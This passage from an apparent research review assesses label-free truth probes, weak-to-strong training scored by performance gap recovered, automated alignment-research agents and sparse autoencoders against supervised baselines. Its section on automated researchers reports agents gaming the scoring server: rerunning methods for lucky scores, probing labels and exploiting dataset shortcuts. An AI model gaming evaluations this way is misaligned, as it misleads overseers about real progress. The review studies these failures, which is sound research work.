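The clearest example in the 2023 study comes from T5-11B on the topic-classification dataset DBpedia. All the label-free methods scored close to chance, yet logistic regression could solve the task. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the topic was linearly readable but not prominent enough for the label-free methods to find.

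Their ceiling could have been inflated by overfitting, because they scored logistic regression on its own training examples. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments on newer models and kept 30% of the examples for testing. The table gives their accuracies for Mistral 7B on film reviews, with distractions in the prompt. The gap recovered is calculated from these accuracies, with chance (0.50) as the floor.

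| Distraction | Method | Accuracy | Supervised probe | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.51 |

The supervised probe correctly classified 94% of the reviews with random words, so the words had hardly hidden the reviews' sentiment. The label-free methods closed almost none of the gap to the probe.

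Label-free probes might do worse than logistic regression because they have less information, not because they pick the wrong feature. Logistic regression gets the activations of both texts, whereas a label-free probe's answer depends only on their difference. The review appears in both texts, so logistic regression could detect its sentiment from either one even if the difference contained nothing useful. A supervised probe given only the difference would be a stricter ceiling. Laurito and colleagues don't report one, but they show that label-free probes of the same form can reach about 0.8 after a change to the training data, so the difference must contain much of the answer.

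Their test of prompt wording supports the same point without any inserted distraction. Mistral 7B had to judge common claims, many of them designed to mislead. PCA was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt and 79% of the time with an instruction to read each claim literally and avoid common myths. The supervised probe scored 81% with both prompts, so the rewording made the truth easier to find for PCA but not for a method trained on labels.

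When the supervised probe fails along with the label-free method, researchers might try another layer or a more capable model. When the probe succeeds, the label-free method needs some way to distinguish the wanted feature from competing ones, which more unlabelled examples of the same kind are unlikely to provide.

### Normalising each cluster separately

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix that uses no labels. They average the two activation vectors in each contrast pair and cluster the averages. If the inserted words stand out, the "Banana" pairs should form one cluster and the "Shed" pairs another. They then normalise the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster and train the probe as usual.

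In the "Banana" cluster, every "positive" text has a value of +1 along the distracting direction. Their average is therefore also +1, and subtracting it leaves nothing along that direction for the probe to find. The difference between true and false texts remains, because the "positive" texts in that cluster are true for some reviews and false for others.

With random words, this raised CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 and PCA from 0.51 to 0.81. With Alice's opinion, it raised CCS from 0.56 to 0.77, while PCA rose only from 0.68 to 0.69. The share of the gap that CCS recovered therefore rose from 0.07 to 0.61 with random words and from 0.17 to 0.77 with Alice's opinion. The effects of distraction were also weaker than in the original study. On Mistral 7B, only a few CCS probes followed Alice's opinion even with the usual normalisation, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the experiment about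 companies on any of the three models they tried.

The repair would fail if the algorithm grouped the film reviews by their sentiment, because every "positive" text in one cluster would then be true and every "positive" text in the other would be false. Normalisation would remove the information about truth, just as it removes the effect of "Banana". Laurito and colleagues assume that the average of a pair contains no information about the answer, and they list this assumption as a limitation to investigate. The method also didn't make the probes less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

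Canavan and colleagues later tried cluster normalisation on maths problems with a distracting opinion in the prompt, but it did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA. The form of the distraction may explain the difference. Alice's opinion was always one of two words, which produces distinct clusters, whereas the professor in the maths prompts gave a number that changed with each problem.

Schouten and Bloem's reformulation of CCS solves for the probe's direction exactly, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. But it is about as accurate as CCS, so removing the randomness doesn't solve the problem of finding the right feature.

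### Features that stand out more than truth

The three challenges in the 2026 study are distracting features, skewed training sets and questions without a definite answer. The study compares label-free probes and prompts with easy-to-hard methods, which train on labelled examples of an easier task, in this case judging statements about which of two numbers is larger.

It also has two skylines, because it tests both prompts and probes. One is a few-shot prompt with gold labels, and the other is a probe trained on the training set's gold labels. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, with no training beyond pretraining.

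For the first challenge, Canavan and colleagues gave the 8B model a right and a wrong solution to a GSM8K maths problem, along with a claim about which was better. They made one solution, chosen at random, stand out. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given that solution's answer. In the others, the chosen solution had extra punctuation or was in a different tense.

The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the punctuation and within 2 with the change of tense. Because the professor is right half the time, a method with 80% accuracy would drop to 50% if it always agreed with him. It would drop only to 70% if it deferred to him on a third of the problems and answered the rest as well as before.

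Two other datasets already contained a distracting feature, so none had to be inserted. One is LIAR, a set of political statements from a fact-checking website, with uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. Every method's predictions mostly matched the leaning labels when the prompt asked about leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the predictions still matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels for every method except ensembles of PCA probes.

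The results were similar for Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, the predictions of every label-free and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapping agreed with the toxicity labels about as much as with the explicitness labels, or more.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that political leaning and toxicity are more salient to the model. This is plausible, but they infer the salience from the same results it is meant to explain. Measuring how much of the variation in the activations each feature accounts for would be an independent test. With LIAR, unlike with the professor's opinion, an 8B model may also lack the information to judge whether a claim is correct, such as an obscure one about a state budget, and no choice of feature would help with that. Failure should therefore be measured by how far the unsupervised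 method falls below the supervised probe, and agreement with the wrong labels isn't enough to establish it.

### Training sets with few or no examples of one kind

Someone who wants to detect malicious code will have many harmless examples and very few malicious ones. CCS seems badly suited to such skewed data because its centring step gives the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts the same average, which makes it hard to learn that the answer is nearly always "Yes".

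If all the examples are of one kind, even the supervised skyline stops working. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, in their blog post *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, mention the reason, which takes only a few lines to work out. Let d be the difference between the two centred activation vectors in a pair, and suppose every claim in the training set is correct. The usual loss for a supervised probe with weights θ is then

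log(1 + exp(−θ·d))

This function is convex (it curves upwards), so its average over all the pairs is at least its value at the average d. Centring makes the average d zero, so the loss is at least log 2. A probe with all-zero weights already has a loss of log 2, so training with gold labels can't improve on a probe whose output doesn't depend on its input.

Such a probe is another floor. Canavan and colleagues treat it much like one, choosing its sign as they do for random probes. A gold few-shot prompt has a related problem, since all its examples have the same answer. To show what is possible on the task, a skyline would need labelled examples of both malicious and non-malicious code. Comparing it with an unsupervised method would then measure the benefit of having seen malicious code at all, as well as the benefit of the labels.

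The label-free probes did better on maths than we would expect from this argument. When all the GSM8K solutions in the training set were wrong, CCS and PCA ranked the test solutions at least as well as they did after balanced training. When all the training solutions were right, the probes did much worse, as expected.

Canavan and colleagues call the first result surprising and don't explain it. A possible explanation is that wrong solutions differ in how obviously wrong they are. Centring removes the average difference between true and false texts but leaves the variation around that average, which PCA detects. Right solutions may vary less in how right they look, which would explain why training on them worked less well.

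Using AUROC as the measure also helps, because a lopsided training set shifts all the test scores by the same amount. This doesn't affect the AUROC but would affect yes-or-no decisions. After training on wrong solutions alone, a score of zero corresponds to the average wrong solution, so a threshold at zero would accept roughly half of the wrong solutions in the test set.

The second dataset, Ctrl-Z, is closer to a real safety problem. Each example is a sequence of ten commands that GPT-4o mini wrote while working on a computer task. In the malicious sequences, the model also downloaded and ran dummy malware. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of each training set.

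When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe detected malicious commands with an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model, where CCS could reach 0.75 after balanced training. The easy-to-hard probe is trained on labelled statements about the sizes of numbers instead of on the commands, so the balance of safe and malicious commands can't affect it.

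These differences affect how many malicious sequences a detector catches in use. Suppose the scores for safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of the same width, and a company can investigate 5% of the safe sequences. A detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would then catch about a quarter of the malicious ones, and one with 0.87 would catch nearly half.

Balanced training didn't give good results on Ctrl-Z either, which Canavan and colleagues attribute partly to distractions such as the length of the answer. The supervised skyline on this dataset may also be too high, because a weaker model wrote at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A supervised probe could learn to recognise the weaker model's style, which would raise its score without making it better at recognising malware.

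### Questions without a right answer

For the last challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims, for example that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method should give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and intermediate scores to the political claims. This experiment used the 70B model.

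They measured AUROC on the maths problems, along with a quantity they call relative confidence. If G is the set of scores for the maths problems, P is the set for the political claims, and μ is the average of each set, then

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of both sets. Relative confidence is 1 if every political claim gets the average maths score, and 0.5 if the two sets have the same average and spread. It also falls if a method gives the two subjects different average scores. For example, if the maths scores have a variance of 1 and every political claim gets the same score, 2 points from the maths average, relative confidence is 0.33.

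Some label-free and easy-to-hard methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but none reached a relative confidence of 60%. If a method had the same average score on both subjects, its scores for political claims were therefore at least four fifths as spread out as its scores for maths.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly learned to tell maths from politics. Bootstrapping ranked the maths solutions well but treated the political claims like factual ones, and Canavan and colleagues report that it ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct. Bootstrapping tends to produce consistent, predictable labels, and it did so here even though the political questions had no correct answers.

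The supervised probe gave the kind of scores the researchers wanted, but its training labels included a target of 0.5 for every political claim. The gold few-shot prompt similarly labelled those claims "indeterminate". Both skylines therefore used labels that gave the right answers and also marked which questions had none. A third skyline, with labels for the maths problems only, would show how much of the overconfidence comes from lacking labels for the unanswerable questions.

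### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining methods would help. One approach trains a single probe jointly with the CCS loss on hard, unlabelled examples and a supervised loss on easy, labelled ones. The probe should learn from the unlabelled examples which features matter in the task, and the labelled ones should rule out features unrelated to truth.

The other approach is an ensemble of 128 or 256 probes, either random probes or the leading PCA directions. Even if the most salient feature is the wrong one, the right one may be somewhere among the rest. The ensemble adds up the probes' scores, and the researchers tried two ways of weighting them:

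- With **consensus weighting**, each new probe gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples, and −1 otherwise. This stops the probes from cancelling out, but it can also reinforce a distraction that most of them share.
- With **easy-to-hard weighting**, probes that do well on the easy labelled task count for more. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on that task gets about 55 times the weight of a probe with 0.5.

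Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that followed factual accuracy more than political leaning on LIAR, but they didn't avoid the distraction on Civil Comments. On the mixture of maths and politics, a PCA ensemble with easy-to-hard weighting ranked the maths solutions poorly. Rescaling the probes so that the ones with the most variable scores couldn't dominate the sum made the ensembles worse on the maths problems with a professor's opinion.

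The study doesn't include fine-tuning, so it doesn't test ICM in the form that matched gold labels, and it doesn't include weak-to-strong training. It also doesn't consider models that deliberately interfere with attempts to extract what they know. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of school maths and political opinions is unrealistic, and that the sharp contrast between the two made it easy for some methods to sort by subject. For skewed training sets, they also suggest labelling the data roughly with zero-shot prompting and then resampling it to be more balanced, but a distracting feature could make those labels less accurate too.

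### Failure where there are no labels

The researchers found all these failures because they had gold labels for the test questions. A skyline on GSM8K shows how far a method falls short of supervised performance on that dataset, but it can't show whether the method has learned the wrong feature in a set of unlabelled legal documents. Computing a new skyline for those documents would require the missing labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method for detecting illegal behaviour by AI systems could fail in this way without anyone noticing until the consequences were catastrophic.

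Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe that follows an irrelevant feature can have exactly the same CCS loss as one that follows the truth, so the training loss can't be used to detect the problem either. Disagreement between training runs is sometimes a clue. With "Banana" and "Shed", for example, CCS found different features from different starting points. But when Chinchilla's prompts contained Alice's opinion, the runs no longer split into two groups, so their agreement would have been falsely reassuring.

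Testing a probe on a few questions with known answers would catch the crudest failures. A probe that sorts by a random word has only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of getting 18 or more of 20 such questions right, even if researchers use whichever of its two possible labelings scores better. But people can check a probe only on questions they can already answer, so a probe would pass if it tracked a feature that matches the truth on easy questions but not on hard ones. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to have many such features, since predicting text from the internet requires them to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. These beliefs can be just as consistent as the truth.

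## Weak supervision and automated researchers scored by gap recovered

EleutherAI trained a larger model, the strong student, on the answers of a small model, the weak teacher. In this method, called weak-to-strong training, the weak teacher stands in for people supervising an AI system more capable than they are. The skyline is a copy of the larger model fine-tuned on gold labels instead.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) introduced this set-up and the name "performance gap recovered" (PGR). Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents found a training method with a PGR of 0.97. Two human researchers working on the same problem had reached 0.23.

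### The weak teacher as the floor

The floor is the teacher's own score, so a PGR of 0 doesn't mean the student learned nothing. As EleutherAI points out, a student that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would score 0. To score higher, the student's answers have to differ from the teacher's where the teacher is wrong. Some correct supervision still reaches the student indirectly, because researchers usually train the teacher on gold labels for a separate set of examples.

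When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher, raised this to nearly 80%. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, plain training on weak labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

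Burns and colleagues could see gold-label scores while developing their methods, so they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that work. In one reward-modelling experiment, they first trained the student on chat transcripts without the ratings. This extra step also helped models trained on gold labels, so they also applied it to the model that set the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) still rose by about 10 to 20%, but it would have risen more if they had kept the old ceiling.

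### Nine agents working on one score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe Anthropic's experiment in detail. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters. The three tasks were predicting which of two chat responses people prefer, judging whether a maths solution is right, and judging whether a program is right. Each task had one test set similar to the training data and one different from it.

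| Task | Training and similar test data | Different test data |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Maths | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Coding | Easy to medium TACO problems | Medium-hard to very hard TACO problems |

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, a label-free method based on the student's zero-shot answers, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher. The best PGR on chat preference was 0.23.

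Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the same task, sharing their findings and code. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. After five days and 800 cumulative hours, their best PGR was 0.97, and the work had cost about $18,000. Without separate starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human result.

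Many of their methods select which weak labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.75, mainly keeps examples whose weak labels fit the way the student's activations group them. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, gives more weight to weak labels that agree with a CCS probe, then adjusts the student until its answers stay consistent when the two chat responses are swapped. It trains 16 students this way and averages their predictions.

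### What a PGR of 0.97 measures

The agents never had the gold labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods.

Some agents gamed the set-up by retraining models repeatedly and keeping the luckiest results, or by using the scoring interface to learn about the labels. On maths and coding, they also found patterns in the datasets that predicted the labels without the teacher or the student's own knowledge. Some of these shortcuts also worked on the different test data, so a high score there didn't rule them out. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the set-up. The main result comes from chat preference, which was harder to game.

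Repeated scoring inflates the best result even when nobody cheats. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, each accuracy score has an independent random error of 1 point, and the floor and ceiling are 20 points apart. The best of the 150 scores will be about 2.6 points too high on average, which adds 0.13 to the PGR. If the gap is only 5 points, the same error adds about 0.5. In practice, methods scored on the same questions share much of their error, so the inflation would be smaller. The rise from 0.23 to 0.97 is therefore unlikely to be all luck, but 0.97 is probably an overestimate.

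There is some evidence that ordinary searches by AI agents overfit less than one might fear. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents improve models on eight datasets using validation scores. They then compressed each winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens and gave it to a fresh agent with no access to those scores. The fresh agents largely reproduced the performance. Such a short prompt has little room for the quirks of a particular validation set, and a standard bound makes this precise:

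|validation accuracy − true accuracy| ≤ √[ln(2M/δ) / 2n]

Here M is the number of possible descriptions of a strategy, n is the number of validation examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. In another experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. With up to 50 models, the seventh improvement can come after any of about 14 million sequences of feedback. With 5,000 validation examples, the bound at the seventh improvement is 4.7 points if it must hold with 95% confidence at all seven improvements. An error of that size is small for accuracy, but it is almost a quarter of a 20-point gap.

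The result changed when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, results were more than 10% better on the validation data than on fresh data. Wen and colleagues' agents were in between, since they had no direct access to the labels but could have their work scored an unlimited number of times.

The ceiling is another reason for caution. Averaging 16 students, or averaging answers over both orders of the responses, would probably also help a model trained on gold labels. Unless the ceiling includes the same steps, part of a high PGR comes from better training in general rather than from overcoming weak labels. A fixed ceiling also becomes easier to reach when 800 hours of search go into the methods and none into the ceiling. Giving both models the same extra training, as Burns and colleagues did, would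 help to separate these effects.

A successor study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), uses a perfect benchmark score as its upper reference instead of a trained model's score. It had agents reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy, and measured progress from the untrained model's score towards a perfect one. No method can exceed this reference, and it doesn't depend on how well anyone tuned a model. But it may be out of reach for any training method, so closing 30% of the distance could be a poor result or close to the best possible.

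Chen and colleagues warn that their best result for each problem is "biased upwards" because it is the highest of roughly 150 scores. They used a held-out benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, then audited its behaviour in simulated conversations. The audit played no part in choosing the method, so it is a cleaner test. They also monitored the agents and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, an agent had rerun an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

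### From chat to maths, code and a larger model

Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' ideas from the chat preference task and tested them on maths and coding. They allowed changes to settings such as the learning rate but not to the methods themselves. The best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its teacher on coding. It relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker for code.

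The 0.94 on maths is better evidence for the method than the 0.97 on chat, because the agents developed the method on chat questions. Retuning may have helped it fit the maths dataset, but it's hard to see how luck on chat questions could produce such a high score in maths.

A trial at production scale was less successful. Wen and colleagues applied one of the top ideas to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The model's score on a held-out evaluation rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They give no floor or ceiling for this trial, so the gain can't be converted into a PGR.

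Anthropic's two accounts differ on which idea the trial tested. The summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78. If the technical report is right, the trial didn't test the method that scored 0.97.

The method in the technical report estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example and relies more on the strong model's preference when the teacher seems unreliable. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, because they asked the model to choose "A" or "B" without reasoning first. The trial doesn't show whether the method fails on larger models or just needs a better way to elicit preferences.

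### Separating transfer loss from supervision loss

A student may do badly on new data for reasons other than its weak labels, since a model trained on gold labels from the original dataset might do badly too. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses two ceilings to separate failures caused by weak labels from those that gold labels would not prevent.

They trained reward models on six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Each student learned from one dataset, the source, and then faced the others in its category without further training. For each of these targets, one ceiling is the strong model trained on the target's gold labels, and the other is the strong model trained on the source's gold labels. With all three models tested on the target,

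target ceiling − student = (target ceiling − source ceiling) + (source ceiling − student)

The first bracket is the transfer loss, which remains even with gold labels from the source. The second is the supervision loss, the further drop from using weak labels. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.6% on the Anthropic Helpful dataset when trained on that dataset's gold labels. When trained on HelpSteer3 instead, it scored 61.0% with gold labels and 54.4% with weak labels. The 18.2-point shortfall consists of 11.7 points of transfer loss and 6.6 points of supervision loss, allowing for rounding.

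The next table gives the average losses in percentage points over all 24 combinations of model, source and target. SEAM has the strong model write reasons for preferring a response and lets the weak model choose the final label. ANCHOR, the method Le and colleagues propose, penalises the student when its activations move far from those of the pretrained model.

| Training method | Transfer loss | Supervision loss | Total |
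|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weak labels | 5.22 | 1.15 | 6.37 |
| Weak labels with confidence loss | 5.22 | 1.05 | 6.27 |
| SEAM | 5.22 | 2.83 | 8.05 |
| ANCHOR | 5.22 | 0.23 | 5.45 |

With plain weak labels, more than four fifths of the 6.37-point shortfall is transfer loss. Replacing the weak labels with gold ones from the same source would gain only 1.15 points on average, so a researcher who attributed the whole shortfall to weak supervision would be working on the wrong problem.

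ANCHOR's 0.23 is harder to interpret because its penalty changes the training as well as the response to weak labels. The penalty might also help a model trained on gold labels to transfer. If so, a source ceiling trained with the same penalty would be higher, and more of ANCHOR's shortfall would count as supervision loss.

The source ceiling can be lower than the floor. When Qwen3 8B was trained on gold labels from HelpSteer3, it scored 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful, while its weak teacher scored 59.4%. A PGR calculated from these scores would have a negative denominator. Students can also score below their teachers when the data changes, as they did on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025).

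### Why students can score above the ceiling

When tested on the same dataset they had trained on, ANCHOR's students scored an average of 0.11 points above the ceiling set by models trained on gold labels. They beat the ceiling in eight of 12 combinations of model and dataset, with results ranging from 2.5 points above it to 3.2 points below. A test on 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 1.4 points at 75% accuracy, so the average lead is best read as a tie.

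Le and colleagues also found that students trained on plain weak labels beat the ceiling in five of the 12 combinations, so ANCHOR's penalty can't be the whole explanation. The form of the labels may matter, since the weak teacher gives probabilities, such as 0.55 for a close call, while a gold label just marks one response as better. If human raters often disagree about close calls, the teacher's uncertainty may make the student less likely to overfit. Narrow gaps between floor and ceiling distort the PGR here too. Where the two were only 0.08 points apart, ANCHOR's lead of 2.21 points over its teacher became a PGR of about 28.

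Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, report larger gains over the ceiling on maths problems. In the first stage of their method, the weak model answers each question ten times. The student trains only on questions where enough answers agree. This makes the labels more accurate but removes many of the hard questions. In the second stage, the trained student answers the discarded questions, and those with enough agreement go back into the training set. A fresh copy of the strong model then trains on both groups.

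The table shows their results for 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek students. The last column averages the PGRs they list for different agreement thresholds in the second stage.

| Student and dataset | Weak teacher | Best student | Gold ceiling | Best PGR | Average PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 1.21 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8 | 35.2 | 33.2 | 1.21 | 0.86 |
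| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4 | 21.8 | 19.6 | 1.27 | 1.01 |

Each best score is the highest of 13 to 16 settings, as measured on the test questions. The MATH test had only 500 questions, so Llama 3 beat the ceiling by 10 questions and DeepSeek by 11. When Shi and colleagues tested the same DeepSeek model on 5,000 questions, its PGR fell from 1.27 to 1.07. The averages suggest that the method comes close to the ceiling. That is still a large improvement over plain weak labels, which gave Llama 3 a PGR of only 0.07 on GSM8K.

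Passing the ceiling is also more plausible on tasks like these, where a label is a whole written solution. Two solutions can reach the same correct answer while one teaches the reasoning better, so gold solutions aren't necessarily the best training data. Shi and colleagues found that the reasoning matters a great deal, since students trained on bare answers did worse than their teachers. Something similar may happen when models learn from demonstrations of a task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), students that learned from a weak model's attempts at simulated science tasks outperformed a ceiling model trained on expert demonstrations.

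Shi and colleagues also tested their method on three classification datasets, where labels give only the correct category, with no reasoning that could vary in quality. The students' best PGRs on these datasets were between 0.40 and 0.66, well below the ceiling.

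## Sparse autoencoders and steering compared with labelled features and fine-tuning

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that splits a language model's activations into thousands of features without using labels. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as baseball or French. Researchers use these features to detect a concept in a text, or to steer a model by changing its activations during generation so that the concept appears in its output.

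SAEs have usually done worse than methods that use labels. On a benchmark of 500 concepts, SAE features detected concepts with an average AUROC of 0.70, while directions computed from labelled examples scored 0.94. When researchers used labels to choose the best SAE feature for each concept, the score rose to 0.92. Most of the shortfall in detection therefore came from picking the wrong feature, but steering was much harder to improve.

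### Features without an answer key

An SAE converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)  and  x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

Here σ is a function that sets low values to zero. Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and each row of W₂ is that feature's direction among the activations. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

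‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (penalty for active features)

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate and the second keeps the number of active features small. The features have no names at this stage. A language model usually reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and writes a short description of the feature. The website Neuronpedia publishes many of these descriptions.

Researchers train SAEs because nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses, and without that list it is hard to judge whether an SAE's features are good. A low training loss shows that a few features can reconstruct each activation, but those features might not match any concept or affect what the model does.

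### A dictionary built from labelled attributes

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) made an answer key for one small task. In this task, GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had traced which attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between words) do this. Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that should come next, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

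Makelov and colleagues computed one feature for every value of every attribute. The feature for "the next name is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts:

u(Mary) = mean activation when the next name is Mary − overall mean

They then approximated each activation as the overall mean plus three features, one per attribute. To change "Mary" to "Anna" inside the model, they subtracted the feature u(Mary) and added u(Anna). Simple averages work here because the three attributes are independent in the prompts. If "Mary" always came first, its feature would also contain information about word order. For other tasks, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting the features by regression.

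They tested this supervised dictionary before using it as a reference. GPT-2 Small could still do the task when they replaced its activations with the three-feature approximations. Removing the approximations hurt performance about as much as replacing the activations with their overall mean. When they used the dictionary to edit a name or the order of names, the model predicted the same next word in more than 80% of cases as when they swapped in real activations from a prompt with that change. This is weaker evidence for edits to the repeated name, because the prediction was often the same without any edit.

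These tests make the dictionary a more convincing skyline than access to labels alone would. They show that a few features are enough to describe and control the activations for this task, so a lack of such features in the activations can't explain an SAE's failure.

### Where the autoencoders fell short

Makelov and colleagues trained some SAEs on activations from the task's prompts and others on activations from web text. The task SAEs reconstructed the activations significantly, but not disastrously, worse than the supervised dictionary did, and the web-text SAEs did worse still.

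In the editing test, an algorithm chose which SAE features to remove from the original activation and which to add from the target activation. It could choose different features for every prompt, so the test didn't require any feature to mean "Mary". With up to six changes, the task SAEs could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the next name. The supervised dictionary only had to swap one feature for another. The web-text SAEs often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect, and some of these edits replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. Edits that large are poor evidence of control, since replacing an entire activation with the target would always work.

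Makelov and colleagues also set a floor using SAEs whose feature directions stayed at their random starting values. The ordinary task SAEs edited much better than these random-direction SAEs. The web-text SAEs edited only about as well as the random-direction ones, although the latter had the advantage of training on the task's prompts.

The SAEs did better on interpretability, so features can be easy to recognise and still give poor control. Many SAE features were active mainly for a particular name, a group of names, or a name in a particular position. Keeping only the features that matched such descriptions well often preserved much of the model's performance.

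The supervised dictionary also helped to explain two of the failures. Makelov and colleagues call the first **feature occlusion**. In one attention head, the next name and the repeated name had about the same effect on the model's prediction, but the SAEs learned many features for next names and few for repeated names across a wide range of training settings. The supervised features for next names were slightly longer vectors than those for repeated names. When the researchers shrank the next-name part of the activations, the SAEs learned more features for repeated names. In the second failure, over-splitting, the SAEs divided the order of the names, which has only two possible values, among many features with no clear meaning.

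The comparison may be unfair to SAEs because people chose the three attributes, and an SAE might divide the same information in a different but useful way. The editing test partly addresses this by allowing any combination of features, but its targets still come from the human-chosen attributes, so an SAE could fail it and still be useful for something else. Makelov and colleagues also didn't tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better training might close some of the gap. The web-text SAEs had to describe all kinds of text, while the supervised dictionary only had to describe one kind of sentence.

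*SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to tasks that nobody had traced by hand. It used an automatic method to find the relevant attention heads, then built supervised dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. On a task of continuing a repeated pattern, the supervised edits succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three models. For one group of attention heads in Gemma, SAE edits with 16 changes succeeded 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 0% for no edit. The SAE edits therefore recovered at most about 0.6 of the gap between no edit and the supervised edits. Part of the remaining gap may arise because Venhoff and colleagues reconstructed the outputs of single attention heads with SAEs trained on the model's main stream of activations, to avoid training a new SAE for every head.

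### SAE features as inputs to a probe

An SAE might still be useful if its features make it easier to train a probe. A concept spread over thousands of activation values might correspond to just a few SAE features, and a probe with fewer inputs should need fewer labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Most of their results are for Gemma 2 9B.

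Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The ordinary probes used the raw activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks. Both kinds of probe used the same labels, so the comparison measures the benefit of the SAE features rather than of supervision.

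Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary probes improved results. For each set, they picked the probe with the best score on validation data and then used it on the test data, so that the extra probes couldn't inflate the test score by luck. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, they picked an SAE probe from the larger set on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score was slightly lower than with ordinary probes alone.

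They then made the training data worse in three ways:

- **Scarce labels:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Imbalanced classes:** between 5% and 95% of examples from one class.
- **Noisy labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped.

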